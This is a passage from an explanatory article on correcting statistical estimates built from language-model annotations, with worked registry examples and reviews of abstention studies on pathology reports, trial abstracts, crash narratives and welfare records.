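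The 300 notes must be drawn at random from all the declined notes. If registrars started with the shortest notes, or with those closest to the threshold, they would probably find a different share of positives than in the whole declined group, and the margin of error would not account for that difference.

### Correcting the accepted labels as well

The estimate of 20.0% still depends on the model having made no mistakes in the 7,000 labels the registry accepted. Experts can remove the need for this assumption by also coding a random sample of the accepted notes. The audit sample that the registry draws to monitor errors is sufficient for this.

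Suppose they code 350 accepted notes and find nine positive notes that the model had labelled "no" and two negative notes that it had labelled "yes". The model therefore undercounted positives by a net seven in 350 notes, or 2.0%. This correction raises the rate among accepted notes from 10% to 12%, and the estimate for all patients becomes 0.70 × 12% + 0.30 × 43.3%, or 21.4%, with a margin of about 2.1 points.

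In general, let m be the model's label for a note and y the expert's label. If experts code a random sample of the notes, the corrected average is

$$\bar{m}_{\text{all}} + \left(\bar{y}_{\text{sample}} - \bar{m}_{\text{sample}}\right),$$

where a bar marks an average. The first term is the average model label over all the notes, and the second is the average correction in the sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, used this approach to calculate valid confidence intervals for averages, regression coefficients and other quantities without any assumptions about the model. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that survey statisticians have used the same formula for averages since the 1970s.

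The model's labels reduce the margin of error despite their mistakes, because the margin depends on how much the corrections vary, and most corrections are zero. If experts coded 650 notes drawn from all 10,000 and ignored the model, the margin would be 3.2 points. To match the 2.1 points obtained with the model's labels, they would need to review about 1,440 notes, at an extra cost of about $9,500.

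As in any audit, a second expert should settle each disagreement, because expert mistakes can easily swamp such a small correction.

### When a low error rate still gives a bad estimate

A data set can have very few errors and still give a badly wrong rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows this for rare findings. Let θ be the true rate, r the share of positives that the model finds and f the share of negatives that it wrongly labels positive. The measured rate is then

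$$r\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta).$$

If ten of the registry's 10,000 notes describe a rare finding, and the model finds 90% of positives and mislabels 0.1% of negatives, it will record about nine true cases and ten false ones. Only 11 labels in 10,000 are wrong, but the measured rate is almost double the true one. Experts could remove the false cases by reviewing all 19 notes labelled positive, for $228, but finding the missed case would be much harder.

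Errors do the most damage when they are related to what the researcher is studying. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, to estimate how much more remote jobs pay. The model missed 55% of the remote jobs, but it rarely labelled an on-site job remote, so checking only the postings it flagged as remote would have suggested that it was very precise.

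Within otherwise similar groups, the remote jobs that the model missed paid about 8% more than those it found. The model tended to find jobs whose short postings mentioned remote work at the top, and to miss those that mentioned it once in a long posting. Long postings were usually for better-paid jobs. The pay gap estimated from the labels was about 9%, compared with 15% after correction. When Farahat kept the same number of misses but chose them at random, two thirds of the bias disappeared.

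A registry could have the same problem if its model misses complications in long notes, since sicker patients have longer notes. Farahat recommends checking both positive and negative labels, and hiding the outcome from the checkers. In one comparison, a reader's labels for remote work tracked salary about three times as closely when the reader could see the salaries as when they were hidden, although the evidence for that difference was not conclusive. Registrars checking labels for a survival study should not see how long the patients lived.

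Applying a single average correction to all notes can also distort comparisons between hospitals. Suppose the model's rate is 1 point too low at one hospital and 6 points too low at another. The correction adds the same amount to both rates, so the difference between them is still off by 5 points. Mozer shows that this error remains no matter how many notes experts review. The researcher has to calculate a separate correction for each hospital, which takes more reviews.

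### Giving every note a known chance of review

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a closely related method called design-based supervised learning. It lets some notes have a higher chance of expert review than others, and it works for regressions in which the coded variable is the outcome. The analyst replaces each label with

$$\tilde{y} = g + \frac{R}{\pi}\,(y - g),$$

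where g is a prediction from the model's label and other information, y is the expert's label, π is the note's chance of review, and R is 1 if an expert reviewed it and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a declined note is truly positive, the model's prediction is 0.4, and the note has a 10% chance of review. If nobody reviews it, its value is 0.4. If an expert does, its value is 0.4 + 0.6/0.1 = 6.4. A value of 6.4 is meaningless for one patient, but the average over many such notes is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 6.4 = 1, the correct value. The average would still be 1 with any other prediction, so a biased model does not bias the final estimate, though a better prediction reduces the margin of error.

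The method requires π to be known and above zero for every note. A pure threshold rule breaks this requirement if experts review every declined note and no accepted ones, because π is then zero for the accepted notes. The data cannot be used to correct the model's errors on those notes.

Egami and colleagues found that ordinary analysis can fail even with accurate labels. In a simulated regression with 90% accurate labels, only 40% of the nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. They also estimated how common misinformation was in a set of texts that a model had labelled with 78% accuracy. The model's labels alone gave an estimate that was 9 points off. Using their method to combine these labels with 100 expert labels gave almost no bias and a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. On a set of toxic comments, where the model was only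 57% accurate, the typical errors were 4.9 and 5.0 points, so using the model barely helped.

The method gives an estimate for a whole collection and does not fill in missing labels for individual patients. It assumes that all the documents are available when the analyst draws the sample, so a registry that receives notes every week should sample some from each week.

### Using the model's confidence to choose which notes to review

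A reviewer learns more from notes on which the model is likely to be wrong. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, use this in a method called confidence-driven inference:

1. The model labels every text and states how likely each label is to be right.
2. People label a first batch of texts, and a small statistical model learns to predict the size of the language model's error from its stated confidence.
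3. Each remaining text gets a chance of human review proportional to the square root of its predicted squared error. The researchers update the predictions as more human labels come in.
4. The final estimate weights each correction by one divided by the text's chance of review.

As in an audit that samples doubtful labels more often, the weighting removes the bias that would otherwise come from reviewing mostly doubtful texts. For an average over n texts, the estimate is

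$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\left[\lambda m_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - \lambda m_i)\right],$$

where m is the model's label, y is the human label, π is the text's chance of review, and R is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise. The number λ sets how much the estimate relies on the model. At 0 it ignores the model's labels, and at 1 it uses them fully. The method chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance.

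Gligorić and colleagues tested the method on five quantities with GPT-4o and an average of 500 human labels. Two were the effects of hedging and of words such as "we" on how polite an online request seemed. The third was whether headlines with words such as "expert" or "proven" were more likely to treat global warming as a serious concern. The last two were the shares of news articles that leaned left and right. In the table, a gain of 30% means that 500 human labels with the model gave the same precision as 650 without it. The intervals were meant to contain the answer from the full data 90% of the time.

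| Quantity | Gain from confidence-driven inference | Gain when people labelled texts at random | Model-only intervals containing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging and politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| "We" and politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Affirming words and global warming | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Left-leaning articles | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Right-leaning articles | 64% | 61% | 90% |

The intervals from confidence-driven inference contained the answer 91% to 97% of the time. GPT-4o's labels alone gave the wrong direction for the global-warming result, although it agreed with people more closely on those headlines than on the other two sets of texts.

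Only part of the gain came from the model's confidence. The comparison method in the third column fixed λ at 1, so it could not rely less on poor labels. For the two politeness effects, the new method also favoured texts with more influence on the result, which probably explains part of the 319%. In a separate test on the headlines, Gligorić and colleagues added so much noise to the confidence scores that the scores hardly distinguished right from wrong labels. The gain fell only from 43% to 41%, which suggests that much of it came from choosing λ well. A registry with a poor confidence score could still benefit, but it is unlikely to save three quarters of its reviews.

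### Notes with no single right label

All these corrections treat the expert's label as the truth. That does not work for notes that support two answers. Nakamura and colleagues, whose experiments found that people and models tend to disagree on the same texts, propose calculating the range of results that different reasonable labels would allow. Let m be a note's recorded label, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and let A be 1 for an ambiguous note and 0 for a clear one. For N notes, the true rate θ then satisfies

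$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} m_i\,(1-A_i) \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \bigl[m_i\,(1-A_i) + A_i\bigr].$$

The lower bound counts every ambiguous note as "no", and the upper bound counts every one as "yes". Clear notes keep their labels.

Suppose that, of the 300 declined notes that experts reviewed, 100 were clearly positive, 140 were clearly negative and 60 could reasonably get either label. Experts who had to choose entered "yes" on half of the 60, which brought the positives to 130. If only declined notes are ambiguous and the accepted labels are correct, the rate for all patients lies between 7% + 0.30 × 33.3% = 17% and 7% + 0.30 × 53.3% = 23%. Adding the sampling error at each end widens this to about 15% to 25%. That is much narrower than 7% to 37%, because a missing label now widens the range only if a careful reader could not have settled it.

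To apply the method to a whole collection without reading everything, Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement between models as a first guess, Â, at which texts are ambiguous. People then judge a random subset, and the analyst replaces A in the bounds with

$$\tilde{A}_i = \hat{A}_i + \frac{S_i}{\Pr(S_i=1)}\,(A_i - \hat{A}_i),$$

where S is 1 for texts in the subset. Suppose the models disagree on 10% of all notes. In a random 500, experts find that 24 of the 50 disputed notes are actually clear, and that four of the undisputed ones are ambiguous. The correction is (4 − 24)/500, or −4 points, so the estimated share of ambiguous notes is 6%.

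Calling a clear note ambiguous makes the range wider than necessary, while overlooking an ambiguous one can make it too narrow. Nakamura and colleagues therefore advise treating a text as ambiguous whenever a reasonable alternative label cannot be ruled out.

The range is as wide as the share of ambiguous notes, so it is of little use for a variable like "reason treatment stopped" if experts are evenly split on 60% of notes. For comparisons, a smaller share of ambiguous notes is enough to make the range too wide to be useful. If 6% of notes are ambiguous at each of two hospitals, the range for the difference between their rates is 12 points wide, and it could not show which hospital had the higher rate unless the gap was more than about six points.

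Nakamura and colleagues faced this problem when they studied which countries describe climate change as a security threat in United Nations speeches. They judged 24 of 200 randomly chosen passages to be ambiguous, and seven models labelled all 4,525 passages. Reasonable choices about the ambiguous passages could reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Design-based supervised learning gave a much narrower interval on the same data, but only because it assumed that each passage had one right label. When the range of estimates is this wide, the researcher should go back to the codebook or choose a more observable variable.

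### How the choice of model and prompt changes conclusions

The researcher also has to choose a model, a prompt and a threshold, and each choice can change the result. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Large Language Model Hacking*, using 37 annotation tasks from 21 published studies. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models, with several prompts for each model. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

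GPT-4o, the best model, found a significant difference in 26% of the comparisons where human labels showed none. Where human labels did show a difference, it missed the difference in 32% of comparisons and got the direction wrong in another 4%. The average of these two error rates was 31%, compared with 50% for the smallest models.

A dishonest researcher could reach wrong conclusions much more often by picking the model and prompt that gave the desired answer. In 94% of the comparisons with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Researchers could also hide 98% of the real differences and reverse the direction of 68%. These figures are high partly because each comparison had about 90 or more combinations, and a few will be wrong even when most are right. But a researcher restricted to the seven best models could still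 produce a false difference in 70% of cases.

The models are old by current standards, and Baumann and colleagues limited their answers to 20 tokens, so newer models that reason before answering may do better. The comparison with human labels is also harsh when p-values are near the usual cutoff of 0.05, because a few changed labels can reverse the conclusion. Still, accuracy alone was a poor safeguard against wrong conclusions. On one task, some combinations had an F1 score of 93% but led to wrong conclusions half the time. High agreement among human annotators did not predict fewer wrong conclusions either.

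Baumann and colleagues also tested the corrections. Confidence-driven inference reduced the rate of false differences to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. Mixing human and model labels without a correction left the rate at 30% or more. But the corrected estimates had wider margins of error, so they missed real differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels gave the fewest wrong conclusions on average, about 20%.

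That last result seems to conflict with Gligorić and colleagues' claim that model labels cannot make the estimate worse. Their guarantee applies to large samples, and they tested only five quantities, so it may not hold for the small samples and weaker models in the other study. A researcher should also calculate the estimate from the expert labels alone, and rely on the model only if it makes the confidence interval clearly narrower. The researcher should choose the model, prompt and threshold before seeing any results, and report the results for a few reasonable alternatives.

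### Planning reviews for the table and for the estimate

An accurate dataset and an unbiased estimate require different kinds of expert review. The table below compares three review plans for the lymph-node variable, using the error rates from the earlier samples and assuming that experts make no mistakes.

| Reviews | Cost | Finished table | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 declined notes | $36,000 | No blanks, about 220 wrong labels | 19.9%, about 1.4 points too low |
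| Random 300 declined and 350 accepted notes | $7,800 | 2,700 blanks, about 210 wrong labels | 21.4%, give or take 2.1 points |
| All 3,000 declined and a random 350 accepted notes | $40,200 | No blanks, about 210 wrong labels | 21.3%, give or take 1.3 points |

The first plan, the pure threshold rule, gives doctors and registrars a nearly complete table with about 2% of labels wrong, but a researcher using the table could not discover that the rate estimated from it was too low. The second plan costs about a fifth as much and gives a sound estimate, but it is no use to someone who needs to know which patients had cancer in their nodes. A registry that needs both the table and a sound estimate can add the 350 accepted notes to the first plan for $4,200.

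A guarantee on the table's total error does not replace that random sample. If PAC Labels keeps errors below 5% of all labels and the true rate is 20%, the rate in the table could still be anywhere between 15% and 25%, depending on whether the errors are mostly missed cases or false positives.

For each note, the registry should store the label, who supplied it, whether the model declined, and the note's probability of expert review. Later researchers need that probability to weight the data correctly, and they cannot work it out from the finished table. If registrars also review notes for other reasons, such as a doctor's complaint, the registry should mark those notes so that nobody mistakes them for part of the random sample.

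## What trials in medicine and crash reporting have measured

Researchers have tested abstention on pathology reports, trial abstracts and police reports. Coverage ranged from under 1% for some variables to almost 100% for others, and it usually depended more on the variable than on the model.

### Cancer pathology reports

An early trial at Stanford used simple classifiers based on word and phrase counts to find diagnoses and operations in pathology reports. The researchers asked seven clinicians and abstractors how many charts they would review by hand to avoid one error. After dropping one outlying answer, they weighted a false "yes" as equal to 13.5 reviews and a false "no" as equal to 8. They then chose the two probability thresholds that gave the lowest total of manual reviews and weighted errors. Every chart with a probability between the two thresholds went to a person.

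For glioblastoma, a brain cancer, the classifier abstained on 43% of charts. Accuracy rose from about 89% when it labelled every chart to about 96% on the charts it kept, and total cost fell by 51%. Among the accepted labels, 9% of the "no" labels were wrong, compared with 2% of the "yes" labels. For three rectal cancer variables, the classifiers abstained on 5% to 10% of charts and cut costs by 16% to 41%.

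The team later added depression as a variable and varied the prices. The classifiers then declined from 0% to 97% of the depression notes, and the change in total cost ranged from a 58% saving to a 9% increase. The methods are old, and the first trial's test sets held only about 250 charts each. Many patients also had more than one chart, so a random split of charts could put the same patient in both the training and the test data, which would inflate the results.

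Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, used 1.04 million pathology reports from the Louisiana and Kentucky cancer registries. They trained a neural network, of a type older than today's language models, to abstain and tuned it to reach 97% accuracy on each of five variables.

| Variable | Accuracy without abstention | Reports declined at the 97% target |
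|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (such as benign or malignant) | 98.0% | 0.3% |
| Site | 91.8% | 17.5% |
| Laterality (left or right) | 91.7% | 21.5% |
| Subsite | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Histology (tumour type) | 78.6% | 78.5% |

The network had to abstain more often on histology than on subsite, even though it was more accurate on histology. By Kotte's formula, a perfect uncertainty score would have required abstaining on histology for only about 19% of reports, so the network's uncertainty scores did not separate its right answers from its wrong ones well. Only 13% of reports received all five labels, so staff at a registry that needs complete records would still have to read the other 87%.

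The 97% target did not hold for rare tumour types. The network declined 94% of the 9,258 reports on mixed ductal and lobular breast cancer and mislabelled the remaining 550 or so. Some of these errors may come from the labelling, because every report on a tumour carried the tumour's final label, which registrars had sometimes based on other documents. In similar work on 441,732 pathology reports, *Using ensembles and distillation to optimize the deployment of deep learning models* combined several classifiers and raised coverage on histology from 24% to 34%.

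Mallick and Roy (2026), in *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?*, tested two decision models, the same kind of system as Jev. The test covered 25 variables in 1,113 mouth cancer reports from one Indian hospital. The better model, Tev1, was right on 91.7% of all values. Keeping only answers with a probability of at least 0.95 gave 98.9% accuracy at 60% coverage. Tev1's probabilities were well calibrated over all variables together, with an ECE of 0.026.

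A registry that checked only these pooled calibration figures would have missed a failure on bone invasion. In 532 reports the surgeon had not removed any bone, and Tev1 entered "not involved" for all of them instead of "bone not resected". It was right about bone invasion on only 50% of reports, though its answers had an average probability of 0.845. This variable accounts for about a quarter of all its errors.

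Coverage of 60% also overstates the labour saved. With a threshold of 0.8 or higher, at least 89% of the reports contained a value the model had declined to code, so a registrar would have to open nearly all of them. Sending the doubtful values to a stronger model, GLM-5.3-flash, raised accuracy to 98.2%, but that model reached 98.6% when it coded everything itself. The first stage is useful mainly to a hospital that wants to reduce computing or limit how much text leaves its own machines.

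### Labels that need a supporting quotation

Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Show Your Work*, tested a quotation check on the abstracts of 200 cancer trials. Three models decided whether each trial admitted patients with localised cancer, metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread), both or neither. They could also answer "unclear". Each model did the task six times, giving only a label in three runs and adding a supporting quotation in the other three. Another model judged whether each quotation supported its label.

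The table gives coverage, followed by F1 averaged over the four labels. The last column shows the range over three models acting as the judge.

| Model | Label only | Label and quotation | Labels the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2%, 0.910 | 84.3%, 0.916 | 74–79%, 0.924–0.947 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3%, 0.933 | 92.8%, 0.945 | 48–59%, 0.932–0.951 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0%, 0.828 | 94.5%, 0.777 | 67–74%, 0.856–0.917 |

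Windisch and colleagues describe the percentages in the last column as shares of the labels that came with a quotation. But the figures are consistent only with shares of all 600 runs per model, so the table lists them as coverage.

Asking for a quotation did not by itself make the labels more accurate. The share of trials that Claude labeled correctly, by majority vote over its three runs, fell from 78.5% to 72.5%. GPT-5.2's share fell from 78.5% to 77.5% and Gemini's from 93.0% to 91.0%, changes small enough to be chance.

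The judge helped Claude most, but Claude's best filtered result was still below Gemini's unfiltered result on 98% of runs. Switching from Claude to Gemini would therefore have helped more than adding the judge. For Gemini, using the judge reduced coverage by 34 to 45 points with almost no gain. The study did not compare the judge with declining the same number of labels by a method that needs less computation, such as stated confidence.

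Some of the models' errors came from the abstracts. The annotators had used the full articles, and in seven trials the abstract mentioned only metastatic disease although the article reported that the trial also admitted patients with localised disease. In most of their errors, the models answered "metastatic" when the correct label was "both". A quotation from such an abstract can support the wrong label.

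### Fatal crashes in Arkansas

In *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding*, Bharati, Khatri and Bharati (2026) compared six language models' coding of fatal crashes from 2015 to 2025 with the official coding. They matched police narratives to database records by date, time and road name, which gave 4,194 crashes. The narratives averaged 35 words. Each model coded six variables and had to return the code 999 for any variable that could not be determined from the narrative.

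| System | Coverage | Agreement on accepted labels | Agreement on all values | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 High | 43.2% | 88.7% | 38.5% | 0.275 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 42.8% | 87.9% | 37.8% | 0.266 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.8% | 88.1% | 29.1% | 0.195 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.6% | 93.9% | 28.0% | 0.228 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 29.4% | 94.5% | 28.0% | 0.237 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.1% | 89.8% | 22.7% | 0.098 |
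| Keyword rules | 67.2% | about 85% | 57.1% | 0.264 |
| Always the commonest category | 100% | 76.5% | 76.5% | 0 |

When agreement is measured over all values, a blank counts as a disagreement unless the database also has "unknown", which it does for only 50 of 25,164 values. By that measure, always entering each field's most common category (one vehicle, daylight, dry road and so on) scores higher than every model. But it would miss all of the roughly 90 crashes in work zones, and its kappa is zero.

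The keyword rules are a more demanding test. For example, they enter "pedestrian" if the narrative contains a word for one. For four of the six variables, they fall back on a default. Bharati and colleagues made the rules deliberately crude, but the rules' kappa still came within 0.011 of the best model's. An agency should expect a language model to beat rules like these before paying for it.

Rules can work well when documents follow a fixed format. *Who labels best?* compared rules with language models on CT reports that shared one template and concerned pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. The language models did as well as the rules or better, and a system that tried the rules first did best. An audit of 400 randomly chosen fields that the rules had filled found no errors, which puts the error rate for such fields below about 0.75% with 95% confidence.

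### Why the pooled crash figures mislead

Results differed greatly among the six variables. The second column below shows the range of agreement with the database across the six models, again counting blanks as disagreements.

| Variable | Agreement | Commonest category | All six models left it blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian or cyclist involved | 58–98% | 87% | 0% |
| Crash manner (such as head-on) | 53–79% | 55% | 1% |
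| Intersection type | 0.5–44% | 80% | 41% |
| Work zone | 0.2–9% | 98% | 82% |
| Road surface | 0.8–1.4% | 84% | 96% |
| Light condition | 0.5–0.6% | 55% | 99.5% |

On the first two variables, the best models did clearly better than always choosing the most common category. Someone who saw only the pooled figure of 38.5% would reject the models even for these two variables, where they might be useful.

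Pooling also makes the models hard to compare. About 99% of the labels on which Fable 5 matched the database came from the first two variables, so its 94.5% reflects almost nothing about its performance on the other four. GPT-5.5 High attempted more of the intersections and work zones. It entered 3,477 more labels than Fable 5 and had about 820 more disagreements, so about 24% of the additional labels were wrong when judged against the database. At the registry's prices, a label with a 24% chance of error has an expected cost of about $47, compared with $18 for a review. The registry should decline such labels, even though 88.7% looks acceptable as an average.

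### Were the shared blanks right?

Six models left light condition blank in 99.5% of crashes. Their agreement is weak evidence that the blanks were justified, because all six had the same instruction, to use only what the text stated or strongly supported, and nobody read the narratives to check. The models also returned 999 for all 19 crashes whose light condition is "unknown" in the database, but any system that leaves nearly everything blank would do the same.

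The keyword rules' coverage implies that words such as "dark" or "wet" produced only about three labels per 100 narratives for light condition and road surface combined. Most of the blanks on those two variables were therefore probably right, and a better prompt would not help much. The agency could instead use the date, time and place to work out whether the sun was up.

The prompt had no rule for work zones and intersections that a crash report didn't mention, so the models could answer either "no" or "unknown". GPT-5.5 High matched the database on 44% of intersection types and Opus 4.8 on 0.5%. This difference probably has more to do with how each model handled missing information than with how well it read the reports. A codebook rule for missing information would remove most of the difference.

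### What batch prompting may have changed

Bharati and colleagues uploaded a year of narratives at a time, about 500 on average, to each company's consumer website. They used the default settings and ran each file once. They checked that every crash came back exactly once with a permitted code, but this check would not reveal labels attached to the wrong crash or worse coding of narratives late in a file. Chat websites can also let a model write a program to process an uploaded file, in which case the labels would come from keyword matching. The researchers did not record the providers' settings, so nobody can rule that out.

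Grouping questions can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. On 200 reports, Mallick and Roy's second model, Nimble, gave the right T category, a measure of how large a tumour is and how far it has grown, 49% of the time when each request contained 25 questions and 85% of the time when it contained two. Tev1's answers did not change. That test grouped questions about one report instead of grouping several reports together, so it cannot show whether grouping made the crash results less accurate, or by how much. Running a few hundred crash narratives one at a time would be an inexpensive way to find out.

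Matching narratives to records is a smaller concern. About a quarter of the narratives had no match, but keeping only crashes with identical times changed each model's agreement by less than 0.4 points. The same police officer may have written the narrative and filled in the coded fields, which could make agreement higher than with an independent source.

### Requiring several models to agree

In *Beyond human gold standards* (2025), Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues had eight small models read 1,020 abstracts of rheumatology trials. Each model decided whether the treatment was a drug and extracted the number of patients. The system accepted an answer only if enough models gave it. The table shows median results for the drug question across all combinations of the eight models.

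| Agreement required | Abstracts decided | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 models | 99.8% | 92.9% |
| 3 of 4 | 91.8% | 96.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 86.6% | 97.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 76.1% | 98.2% |

As more models were added and agreement requirements became stricter, accuracy approached 100%, but the number of undecided abstracts kept growing. Requiring all three models to agree, rather than two of three, leaves about 240 more abstracts undecided and avoids about 58 errors. That is roughly four extra reviews per error avoided, or about $50 at $12 a review, which is worth paying if an error costs $200. Weaker models mainly reduced coverage. When four of five models had to agree, the most accurate combinations decided about 90% of abstracts and the least accurate about 80%, but the accuracy of those decisions differed little.

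These models seem to have shared fewer errors than the larger ones in other studies, perhaps because the questions were easy. The reference labels also favoured the models, because a fourth reviewer re-read an abstract only when at least four models agreed on an answer that differed from the human one, and could see the models' explanations. The reviewer changed 38 of 88 labels on the drug question and 18 of 45 patient counts, always to the models' answer. Mistakes that people and models shared stayed in the reference labels.

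A more recent review, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* (Wang, Qasem and colleagues, 2026), used two models to screen 1,888 abstracts and had people check any decision with a stated confidence below 80%. The review gives the models' accuracy on 150 abstracts as 78% and 84%, but not how many decisions fell below the threshold or how accurate the rest were. The better model missed 16 of 80 relevant papers. It is unclear why 53% of the 150 supposedly random abstracts were relevant when only 21% of all 1,888 passed the screening.

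### Errors in official records

Ranjit, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants*, measured how often the reference labels were doubtful for suicides in the National Violent Death Reporting System, a US database that annotators code from death investigations. Llama-3-70B, now an old model, agreed with the annotators 85% of the time on average across 50 yes/no variables. Agreement was above 95% on some firearm variables but only about 67% on whether the person had a mental health problem.

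An expert in suicide prevention then read 300 cases on six low-agreement variables without seeing the model's or the annotator's label. The annotator's label was inconsistent with the narrative in 38% of the cases where the two had disagreed and 13% of the cases where they had agreed.

Suppose the model and the annotators agree on two thirds of cases, which is about right for these variables. The model is then wrong 33% of the time when scored against the annotators, but about 29% of the time when scored against the expert. The annotators are wrong about 21% of the time against the expert, so they are still better than the model, but by much less than the 33% figure suggests. In about 40% of the cases where the annotators' label differs from the expert's, the model agreed with the annotators, so rechecking only the cases where the model and annotators disagree would miss these errors.

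The only expert was a member of the research team. The annotators could also have used records that the narratives left out, so an inconsistent label is not always wrong. Ranjit and colleagues advise against using models to check annotators on low-agreement variables. They also recommend that models flag or decline uncertain cases, but they did not test abstention.

Other official records contain errors too. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a study of radiotherapy notes, found through manual review that about 7.5% of the routine reference data did not match the reviewed values. In Mallick and Roy's hospital database, 23 of 1,113 records contained contradictions, such as positive lymph nodes listed alongside a stage that means there are none.

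### Ambiguous child-welfare narratives

In *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification*, Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026) used a 20-billion-parameter model to identify the substances named in child-welfare investigations. A reviewer checked about 100 positive labels for each of seven categories. All the alcohol and opioid labels were right, as were 99% for cannabis, 99% for stimulants and 92% for sedatives, but only 56% for hallucinogens and 35% for inhalants. Pooling the samples gives 83%, which is lower than the figure for five of the categories and much higher than the figure for the other two.

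The two weak categories are rare, and words associated with them also appear in other contexts. The model interpreted "acid" as LSD in a narrative where it meant a solvent for crack cocaine, and it treated a description of tubes for snorting drugs as evidence of inhalants.

In this study, unlike the crash study, the reviewer checked some of the blanks, reading 100 records in which the model had found a substance problem but named no substance. In 92 of them the narrative used only general phrases such as "drug use", so the blank was right. The other eight were so vague that an expert and a model could reasonably disagree about whether there was a problem. Perron and colleagues argue that such narratives limit how well any person or model can do. That is plausible, but with a single reviewer they could not measure how often people would disagree.

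They also did not measure how many mentions of each substance the model missed, though their repeated runs offer some indication. Two runs with the same prompt both found stimulants in 1,647 records and disagreed on another 484. Since 99% of the checked stimulant labels were right, most of those 484 records probably mentioned a stimulant that one run missed. If so, a single run misses at least a tenth of the records that mention stimulants, an error that the 99% figure does not measure.

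### Results side by side

The error rates below are not a ranking, because the variables differ in difficulty and the comparison standards differ in quality.

| Setting | Signal for declining | Coverage | Error among accepted labels | Comparison standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma, Stanford | Two probability thresholds | 57% | about 4% | Abstractors' labels |
| Tumour histology, Dhaubhadel and colleagues | Trained option to abstain | 21% | 2.6% | Registry's final label for the tumour |
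| 25 mouth cancer variables, Tev1 | Probability below 0.95 | 60% | 1.1% | Hospital database |
| Trial eligibility, GPT-5.2 | "Unclear", or a quotation not in the abstract | 83% | about 8% | Annotators with the full articles |
| Fatal crashes, GPT-5.5 High | Code 999 | 43% | 11.3% | Official database |
| Fatal crashes, Fable 5 | Code 999 | 29% | 5.5% | Official database |
| Drug or non-drug trials | Fewer than 4 of 5 models agree | 87% | 2.2% | Human labels, partly revised after model disagreement |
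| Substances in child-welfare records | None | Not reported | 0% (alcohol) to 65% (inhalants) | One reviewer |
| Violent deaths, 50 variables | None | 100% | 15% | Annotators' labels |

Most of these studies leave out several things that a registry would need to know:

- **Coverage and selective risk for each variable.** Bharati and colleagues break down overall agreement by variable, but give agreement on accepted labels only as a pooled figure.
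- **Whether the declined documents contained the answer.** Bharati and colleagues suggest having reviewers grade the evidence in 400 to 600 narratives, without seeing the models' labels.
- **How often experts agree with one another on the same cases.** Without this, a 10% error rate could mean a poor model or a vague codebook.
- **The score of a simple baseline**, such as keyword rules or the commonest category.
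- **Results at a threshold fixed in advance.** Mallick and Roy and Courvoisier and colleagues report many thresholds on one set of documents, without testing a chosen one on new cases.
- **The time and accuracy of people on the declined cases.** None of the studies in the table measured either. Mallick and Roy's estimate of 99.3% accuracy with human review assumes a reviewer who never makes a mistake.
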